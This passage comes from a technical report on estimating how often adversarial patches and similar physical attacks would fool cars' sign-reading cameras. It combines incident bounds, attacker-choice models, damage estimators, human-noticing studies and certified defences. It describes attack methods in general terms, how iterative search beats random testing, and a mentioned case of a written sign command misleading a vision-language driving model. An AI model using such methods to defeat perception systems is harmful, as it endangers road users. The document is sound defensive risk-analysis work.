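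A technically difficult attack can become common once it is sold as a product and pays well. In 2023, security researchers explained how thieves had stolen one researcher's Toyota. The thieves reached the wiring behind a headlight, connected a small device to the car's internal network, and sent forged messages that made the car act as if a valid key were present. They did not need to understand the method, because someone else had built the device for sale. Putting a patch on a stop sign lacks the same financial motive, because it gives the attacker nothing to sell.

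The closest recent comparison is in Denver, where Waymo began offering driverless rides in September 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 3 December 2026) reports that police link one man to at least 30 incidents since then. He blocks the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and throws eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the total cost to Waymo at roughly $2,000.

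This case is useful for estimating A because it shows deliberate and repeated interference with automated cars on public roads. It is not an adversarial attack, since the cone is real and a car that stops for it has detected it correctly. The method requires no printer or knowledge of neural networks, and it works well enough that the man has had little reason to look for a better one.

It also shows how unevenly attempts can occur. Police attribute all thirty incidents to one person, who would have reached more than 120 a year at that rate, since they happened in less than three months. Seven were in October, so most of the others must have been in the few weeks of September and November that the police report covers. A national average would have greatly underestimated the rate in Denver that autumn and overestimated it in most other cities.

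### The most that zero incidents can rule out

If nobody has recorded an attack, the true rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that none has come to light. Statistics can put an upper limit on it. Let λ be the number of attempts per vehicle-year (one car in use for one year), and suppose attempts happen independently at a constant rate. The probability of seeing none in N vehicle-years is then

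P(no attempts) = e^(−λN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record of zero would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λN) to 0.05 gives λN = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, so

λ ≤ 3 / N

This assumes that every attempt enters the record. If people notice and report only a share *d* of them, the record covers only *d* × N vehicle-years, and the bound becomes

λ ≤ 3 / (*d* × N)

Suppose cars with sign-reading cameras have accumulated 10 million vehicle-years, and 1% of attempts end up in a public record. The upper bound is then 3 attempts per 100,000 vehicle-years. At that rate, there would have been about 300 attempts, of which about three would have become known on average, with a 5% chance that none would.

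A refers to a stated area, so the analyst multiplies the bound by the number of cars there. The last column assumes a city with 200,000 suitable cars.

| Share noticed and reported (*d*) | Upper bound per vehicle-year | Upper bound for the city, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 0.06 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | 0.6 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3 in 10,000 | 60 |

The record is compatible with the three attempts a year in the invented example at the start if *d* is 1%, but not if it is 10%. Nobody has measured *d*, so the bound is only as reliable as the guess used for *d*.

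One way to guess *d* is to split it into steps. Perhaps one attempt in ten leads to a failure or complaint that someone looks into, half of those investigations identify the sticker as a deliberate attack on cameras, and a fifth of the identified cases become public. Multiplying these gives 1%. The first fraction is probably the smallest, because most hiding patches have failed on production cars, and a patch that fools no car looks like any other sticker. Even when a patch works, the driver may blame the camera, since glare or a passing lorry can cause the same error. The record therefore supports a tighter limit on the number of successful attacks than on the number of attempts.

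The estimate must also count by attempt. A thousand cars may pass a single patch, but the patch results from one person's decision, so counting each encounter as a separate event would break the assumption that events are independent.

Robotaxis should have a higher *d* because they record what their sensors detect. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf. If Waymo searched all its recordings with a method that could recognise every patch, and found none, the bound would be 3 / 270 million, or about 1.1 attempts per 100 million miles. At the current pace, the whole fleet would face at most 2.3 attempts a year. Such a search would be more informative than a much larger number of vehicle-years in ordinary cars that keep no recordings, although people who dislike robotaxis may not be the ones who would target ordinary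 drivers.

The bound is an upper limit and should not be used as the expected rate when calculating H. An analyst who considered all rates equally plausible before seeing the record would get an average rate of 1 / (*d* × N) from it, a third of the bound. One who considered very low rates more plausible would get less. A first confirmed attack would raise the bound only from 3 / (*d* × N) to about 4.7 / (*d* × N), provided the underlying rate stayed the same.

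### When the attacker changes

That proviso is the method's main weakness. The formula suits parts that wear out, such as brake discs, because publishing research about them doesn't change how often they fail. Publishing an attack on cars can make such attacks more frequent, because attackers can read the paper, copy the pattern and tell others about it.

Even a steady increase weakens the bound considerably. Suppose the 10 million vehicle-years are spread evenly over four years, and the attempt rate doubled each year. Relative to the first year, the rates are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which average 3.75. With zero incidents, the upper bound on that average is 3 in 100,000. If the rate doubles again in the coming year, it will be 16, or 4.3 times the average, so the bound for that year is about 13 in 100,000. For the city, the bound rises from 6 attempts to 26.

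A sudden change is worse, because past records then place no limit on how often people will try. A pattern that works on a popular car might appear online, or a video of a fooled car might attract imitators. The target can change too. In February 2026, The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* described work from the University of California, Santa Cruz on driving systems that use models trained on both images and language. Someone holding up a sign with a carefully worded command could mislead such a model, though according to the article this does not necessarily endanger existing cars yet. The millions of vehicle-years in cars without such models provide no evidence about how often this attack will be tried, so N starts at zero when the first cars with such models go on sale.

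An analyst can make the bound apply to the threat in question by counting only vehicle-years in which the attack was already public and the cars had the relevant software. This makes N smaller and the bound higher.

### Motives and costs

Since the record can't cover new attackers, an analyst also has to consider who would prefer this attack to the alternatives. Attackers have different motives, and a patch is more useful for some of those motives than for others.

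People with a grievance against automated cars want to stop or embarrass them. Tangermann notes that the Denver man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo, although his motive is unknown. Other people have set robotaxis on fire and slashed their tyres. A patch that hides a stop sign would be a poor tool for most of these people, because its effect is uncertain and they would probably not be there to see it. An imitation sign that makes cars stop would suit them better.

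A person who wants attention may value an adversarial patch because it fools a machine and not a human driver. Researchers share that motive, but they test on closed sites. A prankster who has seen a video of such a test may try the patch on a public road.

Criminals who want money have little use for an adversarial patch. They could try to stage a crash for an insurance claim or extort a manufacturer, but both would require the patch to work reliably on a particular car. A hostile state has more resources, but it also has better options than a patch that affects only the cars at one junction. The NIS Cooperation Group is concerned that a supplier under government or military pressure could build hidden functions into its products or distribute them through ordinary software updates, which could reach a whole fleet at once.

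An attacker needs equipment and effort, and risks punishment. A laser attack on a car's sensors can require about $10,000 of equipment, while a patch needs only a printer. Designing a pattern that works on an unfamiliar car may be the biggest obstacle, and a renter who wants to test patterns also has to pay for the car. The legal risk is unclear. In Denver, the district attorney's office told reporters it did not believe the man had committed a crime, because there was no damage, though officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Covering or altering a stop sign would be easier to prosecute, since it also endangers people who have nothing to do with automated cars.

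### Scoring how attractive each attack is

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) quantifies the "daily-life risk" of each type of attack, defined as the likelihood that someone will use it in real life. Chakraborty and Chen describe their work as the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on autonomous vehicles.

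They began by collecting 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception, leaving out any attack that needs access to the inside of the vehicle's systems. The papers contained eight types of attack:

- printed images of objects such as cars or pedestrians
- patches stuck on an object
- camouflage stickers that cover a whole object
- specially shaped 3D objects
- projected light
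- laser or infrared light
- sound aimed at a camera's image stabiliser
- electromagnetic interference

Chakraborty and Chen worked through the steps an attacker would take and identified seven metrics that should affect the choice of attack. Three describe technical performance: the knowledge of the target it requires, its effectiveness (the success rate), and its robustness to weather and light. The next three are deployability (the effort of using the attack in a real place), stealthiness (how hard it is to notice), and cost (what the attacker has to spend). The seventh, evaluation level, records whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation, or on a complete vehicle.

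The score for an attack A with metrics R₁ to Rₙ is

Risk(A) = P(A | R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × … × P(A | Rₙ)

Each term is meant to be the likelihood that an attacker uses A, given one metric. In this first version, Chakraborty and Chen scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. High deployability or stealthiness counts as 1, medium as 2/3 and low as 1/3. Cost is reversed, so low cost counts as 1 and high cost as 1/3.

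| Attack | Score | Cost (cheap = 1) | Deployability | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Camouflage sticker | 0.44 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3D object | 0.33 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Light projection | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Laser or infrared light | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sound | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

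The printed image ranks first because anyone can put one up and passers-by may take it for an advertisement. The patch scores lower because its pattern looks like visual noise. Camouflage patterns also look like visual noise, and they have to cover the whole object. The study recommends that developers and policymakers concentrate on these three attacks.

### Testing the scores

Chakraborty and Chen say that the values are subjective and that finding the real ones would require a user study. A small change in the values can alter the result. If medium counted as 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and the 3D object 0.33, so the 3D object would replace camouflage among the three attacks they single out. Nothing in the method makes 2/3 a better choice than 1/2. The large gap between printed materials and lasers is more reliable because it remains under any reasonable choice of values.

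Leaving out effectiveness is a more serious problem. A patch gets 0.67 whether it works on every car or on none, though attackers presumably prefer attacks that work. None of the seven metrics covers motive either.

The Denver incidents allow a rough check of these scores. A traffic cone is easy to deploy (1), cheap (1) and conspicuous (1/3), so it would score 0.33, the same as a 3D object and half as much as a patch. Yet one man has repeatedly used cones and his own car against robotaxis, while no confirmed attack with a patch is known. He evidently did not need stealth, because the cars he obstructed were full of cameras. Stealth matters much more for a patch that has to stay on a sign for weeks, so a fixed scale can't represent both attackers.

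The formula itself is wrong if the score is meant to be a probability. Chakraborty and Chen justify the multiplication by saying that the metrics affect the likelihood independently. But independence justifies multiplying the probabilities of separate events, and every term here is a probability of the same event, the use of attack A. For example, a fair coin's colour, age and owner don't affect how it lands. The probability of heads is 1/2 given any one of these facts and still 1/2 given all three, but the formula gives 1/8.

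When the metrics are independent of one another, both overall and among attacks that people use, Bayes' theorem gives the correct relation:

P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A | R₁) × … × P(A | Rₙ) / P(A)ⁿ⁻¹

P(A) is the likelihood of the attack before the analyst considers the metrics. Suppose it is 1%, and each of three favourable metrics on its own would raise it to 2%. The product of the three is 0.0008%, which would mean that three favourable metrics together make the attack far less likely. Dividing the product by P(A)², or 0.01², gives 8%. But this correction requires the analyst to know P(A), the base rate that the method was supposed to replace.

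Other features of the table suggest that the scores aren't probabilities. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use a printed image. If an attacker picks one type of attack, the eight probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the scores add up to 2.63. The table also doesn't specify a time or place, so it is unclear whether 0.67 applies to a year, a city or an attacker. The scores can help decide which attacks to study first, but an analyst can't enter 0.67 as A for the patched stop sign or conclude that patches will be 18 times as common as laser attacks.

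*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers and avoids this false precision by assessing the exposure and severity of possible attacks qualitatively. Its measures can rank threats by how exposed a system is to them, but they do not provide an attempt rate or a value for E, the encounters per attempt. Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic evaluations, including studies of whole systems and of how well attacks transfer between models.

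### Modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis, a method from statistics and decision theory, derives the probability of an attack from the attacker's decision. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method for computer networks. In the basic version, the defender chooses security measures, then the attacker observes them and decides what to do.

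The attacker is assumed to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by how likely the attacker thinks it is. If the defender knew those values and beliefs, the choice would be a simple calculation. Since the defender doesn't know them, the method puts a probability distribution on each. A computer then draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out that attacker's best option, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack *a* comes out best is the defender's probability for it:

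p(*a* | *e*) = P(*a* has the highest expected utility for the attacker, given defences *e*)

Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate this with a document-management firm of 60 people and 90 computers, whose competitor may try to overload its website to win its customers. They treat computer viruses differently because most viruses spread indiscriminately, so their arrival is close to random from the firm's side and an ordinary frequency is enough. Similarly, a frequency is enough for graffiti on a road sign that happens to confuse a camera, but an estimate for a patch made to confuse the camera has to account for the attacker's choice.

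This small example uses invented numbers for the patched stop sign and is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose 20 people a year in a city seriously consider interfering with a stop sign. Each would value success at G dollars, and the analyst considers any value of G from $0 to $1,000 equally likely. Each person has three options.

| Option | Attacker's estimate of success | Cost | Expected penalty | Value to the attacker |
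|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of the attacker's own design | 10% or 50%, each equally likely | $100 | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | 0.1G − $200 or 0.5G − $200 |
| Bin bag over the sign | 90% | almost nothing | 5% × $4,000 = $200 | 0.9G − $200 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | $0 |

The penalty for the bag is higher because the bag hides the sign from everyone. The patch has two figures because the analyst is unsure how likely the attacker thinks it is to work, and the attacker's estimate may differ from the patch's real success rate.

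The analyst also thinks that 80% of these people only want cars to miss the sign. The bag is always better for that, so none of them uses a patch. The other 20% want to fool the camera in particular, perhaps for a video, so a bag is no use to them. Those who expect a 10% chance of success never try, since even with a G of $1,000 their expected gain is only $100. Those who expect a 50% chance try if G is above $400, which is the case for 60% of them. On average, 30% of this group uses a patch. That is 6% of all 20 people, or 1.2 attempts a year.

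The advantage over a record of past incidents is that the analyst can change the conditions and recalculate.

| Conditions | Share of the 20 people who use a patch | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% | 1.2 |
| A map check halves the patch's expected success, to 5% or 25% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Someone publishes a pattern that attackers expect to work 90% of the time, and the cost falls to $10 | 88% | 17.6 |

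In the last case the patch is worth 0.9G − $110, so everybody gains more from it than from the bag. People who had no interest in patches switch to them, and the attempt rate rises almost fifteenfold, although nobody's motives have changed. We can't predict this kind of jump from a zero-event bound.

The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. The number 20, for example, comes from outside the method, and doubling it doubles the answer. The method also assumes that attackers weigh costs and benefits, which may describe a car thief better than someone who throws eggs at robotaxis. An analyst working on Denver in August 2026 could have modelled an angry competitor, but would be unlikely to have predicted at least 30 incidents by one person. Even so, the assumptions are visible, so a critic can dispute the $100 or the 20% and see how the result changes. In a feasibility rating or a score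 of 0.67, the assumptions about motive are missing or hidden.

*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to systems that contain AI, with automated driving as its example. The framework divides a system into connected blocks. Each block has a probability that an attack enters there and a probability that its defences fail, and a simulation follows the attack from one block to the next. For a patch, the entry point would be the camera. The entry probabilities add up to 1 because they describe where an attack enters, given that one occurs, so an analyst still has to estimate the number of attacks separately.

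### A range for the patched stop sign

For a city with 200,000 suitable cars, the record supports a range from zero to about six attempts a year, if 1% of attempts become known and attackers behave as they have so far. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, because people who want to disrupt traffic or robotaxis have easier methods that work. The analyst should keep a separate, higher figure for the case in which a pattern that works on a common car becomes public, because averaging the two cases would hide the event that matters most. That figure was 17.6 in the invented example, but a real one could be lower or much higher.

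The estimate also needs a date and a list of events that would make it obsolete, such as a first confirmed attack, a published pattern that someone has tested on a production car, or a software update that changes how the car reads signs.

Better records could narrow the range faster than more years of driving. Road crews could photograph stickers before removing them from stop signs, and manufacturers could log each time the camera misses a stop sign that is on the map. If this raised the share of attempts that are discovered from 1% to 10%, and there were still no known attempts, the upper limit for the city would fall from six attempts a year to 0.6.

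## Estimating how often an attempt succeeds unnoticed

To estimate failures from attempts, an analyst needs the probability that an attempt makes the car's function fail, and some idea of whether anyone notices the patch first. Both depend on the attacker, so the analyst can convert a test result into a probability only after specifying what the attacker knows about the car and how many tries they get.

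### Testing with an attacker who searches

Engineers can test how a camera copes with dirt or rain by adding random disturbances to its images and counting the errors, but this method greatly underestimates an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that one random pattern in a million hides a stop sign from a particular detector. A test with 10,000 random patterns has only a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker with a copy of the detector can instead change a pattern step by step, always in the direction that lowers the detector's confidence, and may find one that works after a few hundred steps.

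*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) therefore requires the test to run real attack programs that match the attacker's knowledge and resources. Those resources can greatly affect the chance of success. In the 2025 tests, two of six patches fooled one car, so an attacker who picked one patch at random would have had a 33% chance of success against it. An attacker who could try the patches on a rented car first would have had a 60% chance of finding a working one after two tries, 80% after three and 100% after five.

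A fixed set of test cases can mislead for the same reason. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, compared two protections for a simulated car that had to stop at a sign. One checked two detectors against each other and against a map of known stop signs, and alerted the driver when they disagreed. The other was a dummy that never gave an alert. The two scored about the same on some of the altered signs, so a fixed test containing only those signs would not have shown that the first protection was better than the dummy.

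The team then used a program to search for a sign that would defeat the working protection, with each result guiding the next choice. It found none in 150 tries, each of which took about an hour to simulate. This indicates how much effort such a search would take an attacker, but it does not give a success probability. The tries were not random draws, so the 3 / N bound used for attempt rates does not apply, and a better search method might succeed quickly. Molina-Markham and colleagues also tested three of the signs with a real vehicle. The signs ranked in the same order as in the simulation, although chance alone would produce that order one time in six.

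### The probability-of-damage estimator

Klemenc and Trittenbach define the probability of damage as

P(damage) = P(success) × P(unnoticed | success)

"Damage" here means a wrong output that nobody notices in time, whether or not it causes a crash. The second factor is conditional on success because patches that work may be easier to see than patches that fail. A large patch, for example, covers more of the sign but also attracts more attention.

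The basic method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by repeating a trial on many sampled cases:

1. Take one case from the sample, such as an image of a stop sign.
2. Run every attack in the attacker's set on it.
3. Discard the results that do not change the model's output.
4. Of the remaining results, keep the one with the smallest perturbation, meaning the smallest change to the original.
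5. Show that result to a person. Count 1 if the person does not notice the change, and 0 if they do or if no attack worked.
6. Repeat for all cases and divide the total by the number of cases.

The fourth step, the attack strategy, assumes that the attacker picks the smallest change that works, because the attacker cannot ask drivers in advance what they would notice. Step 3 also assumes that the attacker can see the model's output, which is necessary for discarding failures. With a production car, that means having access to one and watching its display.

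Step 5 is slow, and a new model or attack would require a new round of viewers. Klemenc and Trittenbach replace the viewers with a curve, Ψ(*d*), which gives the probability that a person misses a perturbation of size *d*. An analyst can estimate the curve once for an application and reuse it for every model. With *d*₁ to *d*ₙ as the smallest successful perturbations in *n* cases, the estimate becomes

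P(damage) ≈ [Ψ(*d*₁) + Ψ(*d*₂) + … + Ψ(*d*ₙ)] / *n*

where a case in which no attack worked contributes zero.

The paper calls Ψ the "detection probability function", although it gives the probability of *not* detecting the change. It also suggests using a curve that never falls as the perturbation grows. Ψ as defined should never rise as the perturbation grows, so an analyst who followed the suggestion literally would give the most conspicuous patches the highest scores.

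An appendix sketches how to fit the curve from only 30 samples, which leaves a wide margin of error. If 15 of 30 viewers miss a patch of a given size, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 31% to 69%.

### An example with ten stop signs

Suppose an attacker has rented a car with the target camera and tries patches of four sizes on ten stop signs. All the numbers are invented.

| Smallest patch that hides the sign | Signs | Chance that nobody notices (Ψ) | Contribution |
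|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the sign's area | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None works | 4 | – | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.2, so the probability of damage is 3.2 / 10 = 0.32. This is the product of a 60% chance of success and a 53% chance that a successful patch goes unnoticed. With only ten signs, a rough 95% range for the result is 0.07 to 0.57, even if the values of Ψ are exactly right.

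Many robustness tests instead use a fixed size limit, treating every change below it as invisible and every change above it as obvious. In this example, a limit of 5% would give a probability of 0.1, 10% would give 0.3, and 20% would give 0.5. Random patterns would succeed much less often. If they hid only one sign, and only at the largest size, the estimate would be 0.01.

For use on a road, "hides the sign" should refer to complete approaches, and not to a single photograph.

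An analyst calculating expected harm should use 60% as the system-level success rate, S, and account for noticing in the exposure and the chance of correction. Using 0.32 as S and also lowering the other factors would count noticing twice.

### Results on four image classifiers

Klemenc and Trittenbach tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They attacked four published models on 200 images, using three attack programs at eight settings each. One model had ordinary training, and the other three had training meant to make them robust. The table also shows the share of images on which an attack succeeded without changing any colour value by more than 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

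| Model | Probability of damage | Success within 2 steps | Success within 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

The order of the second and third models depends on which of the two size limits is used. The estimator doesn't require choosing a limit, but its values for those two models differ by only 0.01, which is too little to base a decision on. Its values do clearly separate the best and worst models from the middle two.

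These values are not probabilities that a real attack would go unnoticed, because the experiment had no human viewers. The researchers instead used the average resistance of the four models, counting a change as hard to notice if it was too small to fool most of them.

With this substitute, the scores of the models in a comparison must average about one half if an attack eventually succeeds on each image, as happened here, and the four scores average 0.49. Four much more robust models would also average about one half, and adding another weak model would lower the scores of the first four. The method can therefore help a manufacturer choose between two sign readers, but using the result in a risk calculation would require data from real viewers.

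### Whether people notice adversarial patterns

The experiment measured the size of an alteration as the largest change to any colour value. Pixel measures of this kind are a poor guide to what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several of them with the smallest changes that people could notice, and none matched. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people looked at altered images, including some of traffic signs, and picked the ones that looked most like the original. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by pixel changes. A distance calculated by a neural network seems to work better. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the best such measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements.

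A patch's style can affect whether people notice it more than its size does. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged whether altered images looked natural. They accepted images with an ordinary adversarial patch 19% of the time and those with a camouflaged pattern 81% of the time, even though the camouflage had no size limit. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference for posters that imitate traffic signs. Only 12% and 14% of people thought the noisy patterns from two earlier attacks were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 41% for the newer, picture-like posters. The smallest successful patch is therefore not always the least noticeable, and an estimator that always selects it can underestimate an attacker who disguises a large patch as graffiti.

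How often people notice a patch can depend heavily on its design. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with the originals. They identified one type of patch 94.5% of the time and another only 4.2% of the time. Drivers would probably notice the patches even less often, because they wouldn't know what to look for or have an original for comparison.

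Two studies came closer to driving, with opposing results. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), 60 licensed drivers watched videos of a simulated drive and pressed a key when something seemed abnormal. They did not know the study was about attacks. In some videos, strips of sunlight on the road imitated lane lines. The drivers missed them in 80% of trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road.

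In the control videos with clear weather and no attack, participants still pressed a key in 14% of trials, compared with 20% during the attack. Most of the apparent detections could therefore be false alarms, and the attack itself may account for only about six percentage points. The simulated car moved at about 10 km/h on an empty road, and 88% of the participants were under 28, so the rates might differ for ordinary drivers in traffic.

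In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), participants hardly noticed the changes a digital patch made to the camera image, but a printed patch led to a takeover rate of 80%. By contrast, respondents to the survey by Sato and colleagues found the two less visible versions of the dirty road patch as harmless as a clean road patch.

None of these studies had people drive past a patched stop sign. Their results are compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 20% to more than 80% that a working patch goes unnoticed. An analyst should calculate with both ends of that range, or show photographs of the actual patch, and of ordinary stickers as a control, to drivers who do not know the purpose of the test.

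### What "unbiased" covers

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true value, and that it gets closer to that value as the sample grows. That value is only the probability of damage for the chosen set of attacks, on cases like those in the sample, with a correct Ψ. A single estimate can still be far off, as the range of 0.07 to 0.57 for the ten signs shows.

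Testing an additional attack either reveals a smaller change that succeeds or leaves the result as it was, so the estimated success rate is a lower limit for an attacker with better tools. That attacker's true rate can be much higher. When Ma and colleagues tested posters imitating stop signs on eight detectors, an older attack succeeded in 17% of cases on average and their new one in 83%. Even an unbiased estimate based on the older attack would have been almost five times too low for someone using the new one. Designing each poster took 27 minutes with the new attack and 47 with the older one.

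The guarantee also does not cover physical conditions missing from the sample. Vassilev and colleagues simulated a stop sign with altered colours and texture in clear weather. At the stopping distance, five detectors had a mean confidence of about 0.40, below the 0.75 that the study required. In another run, a parked ambulance partly covered an unaltered sign, and the mean confidence at the same distance was close to zero. A test on fully visible signs would miss both the effect of the ambulance and any combined effect with a patch.

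The estimate should also subtract failures that would happen without an attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studies printed patterns meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. It reports a net success rate, the rate with the pattern minus the rate with a control.

Finally, the estimator assumes that an attack takes place, so its result contains no information about the attempt rate.

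### How little a small field test can rule out

Tests on real cars include many of the conditions that image tests leave out, but they are expensive, so the samples are small. In the 2025 tests, 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is about 1% to 22%. The upper end is the success rate at which two or fewer successes in 30 would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would.

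This calculation assumes that the 30 combinations were independent random draws from the situations that matter, which they were not. The researchers chose the attacks with the best published records and used the cars they could borrow or rent. Both successes also involved the stop-sign function of one car, so they are closer to one discovery than to two. The interval depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

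| What counts as one trial | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of car, sign and attack | 2 of 30 | 1% to 22% |
| Combination involving a stop sign | 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% |
| Sign-reading function that at least one patch fooled | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% |
| Stop-sign function that at least one patch fooled | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |

The first two rows give estimates of how often a patch works, and the last two give estimates of how many sign readers are vulnerable to at least one of the patches. The last row is the most relevant to whether the stop-sign reader in an untested car is vulnerable, but it rules out almost no possible values.

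Wang, Xie and colleagues report that their overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, but say they could not calculate significance for single combinations because the three runs of each always gave the same result. An exact confidence interval can still be calculated without variation. It is 29% to 100% for three successes in three runs, and 0% to 71% for three failures. Ten successes in ten runs would narrow the first range to 69% to 100%, and 30 in 30 would narrow it to 88% to 100%. They estimate that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

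If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the car that resisted all six stop-sign patches in three runs each, counting the six patches gives an upper bound of 39% on the attack success rate. This is fairer than the 15% from counting all 18 runs, because three runs with the same patch on the same afternoon are not independent. Even the 39% is imperfect, since the patches were not a random sample.

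The aerial study handles this problem by resampling whole vehicles instead of separate views of them. With only three vehicles in the sample, one resample in nine contains the same vehicle three times, which makes the interval very wide. More photographs of those vehicles would not narrow it much. Similarly, testing a fifth and a sixth car would improve the estimate of the risk to other cars more than a hundred extra runs with the first four.

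### What a certificate proves

None of the tests described so far can rule out that an untested patch would work. Certified robustness can rule this out for a limited class of attacks. *CertMask* (2025) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images on which a procedure verifies that no patch within the stated limits can change the prediction.

PatchCleanser, a widely used method from 2022, does this by covering parts of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German traffic signs, placing a blank square at 36 positions in turn. The squares overlap enough that any patch of the permitted size lies completely under at least one of them. An image is certified only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly with each square alone and with each pair of squares,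 a total of 666 predictions.

Suppose an attacker now adds a patch that square X covers. With X in place, the patch has no effect, so the label is correct, and it stays correct whichever second square the method adds. If the method starts with another square, the patch may still be visible and produce a wrong label, but adding X as the second square covers the patch and corrects the label. When the 36 labels disagree, the method accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second square. This check therefore accepts the correct label and rejects any wrong one, whatever the patch looks like.

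With a normally trained network, the method certified only 4.8% of images. A square in the centre often hid the digits, and without them a speed limit sign for 30 looks like one for 50 or 80. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on partly covered signs, which raised the certified share to 60.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7%.

A certified share of 60% means that at most 40% of the images could receive a wrong label, whatever patch of that size an attacker used. With the patches that the team tried, 14.3% received a wrong label. The tests therefore give a lower limit of 14.3% on the worst case for these images, and the certificates give an upper limit of 40%. Both figures include the 6.3% that the system misread without any patch.

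The upper limit applies only to patches that cover at most 2.4% of the image. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, that is a square about 12 centimetres wide. An attacker could use a larger sticker, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The guarantees also weaken quickly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy there is 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label, which a car on the road does not have. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the image may already contain a patch. Its certified accuracy was 44.2% for patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% for patches 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image). In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning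 Models* (2025), two earlier methods could certify nothing once the patch covered nearly a fifth of the image.

Saxena and colleagues used cropped pictures of signs and digital patches. On a road, the car must first find the sign in a much larger image, and a hiding attack targets that step. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first method to provably protect object detectors against hiding patches, and its tests included KITTI, a collection of driving images. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, 2022) improved certified robustness by about 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work, while lowering normal performance by about 1%. Both methods guarantee detection only for certain objects in certain images, and only against patches within their stated limits.

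Computing time is another obstacle. For one sign at 30 frames a second, PatchCleanser needs at least 1,080 runs of the network per second, and about 20,000 if it checks every pair of masks. Certified detection is less demanding because it guarantees a warning instead of the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested it on several image collections, including German traffic signs, with patches covering about 2% of the image.

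These results do not yet put an upper limit below 100% on S for a production car. They could become more useful in cars that remember signs, because a single guaranteed detection during the approach would defeat every hiding patch within the limits. A manufacturer would then need to certify only one frame in each approach, early enough for the car to respond.

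## Combining the estimates into residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. For the patched stop sign, it is the product A × E × S × U × C, if each value describes the car with its safeguards working. All the inputs below are illustrative, and only the success rate is based on a test. Its range is the 95% interval for 2 successes in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

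### From one collision in 10 million years to one a year

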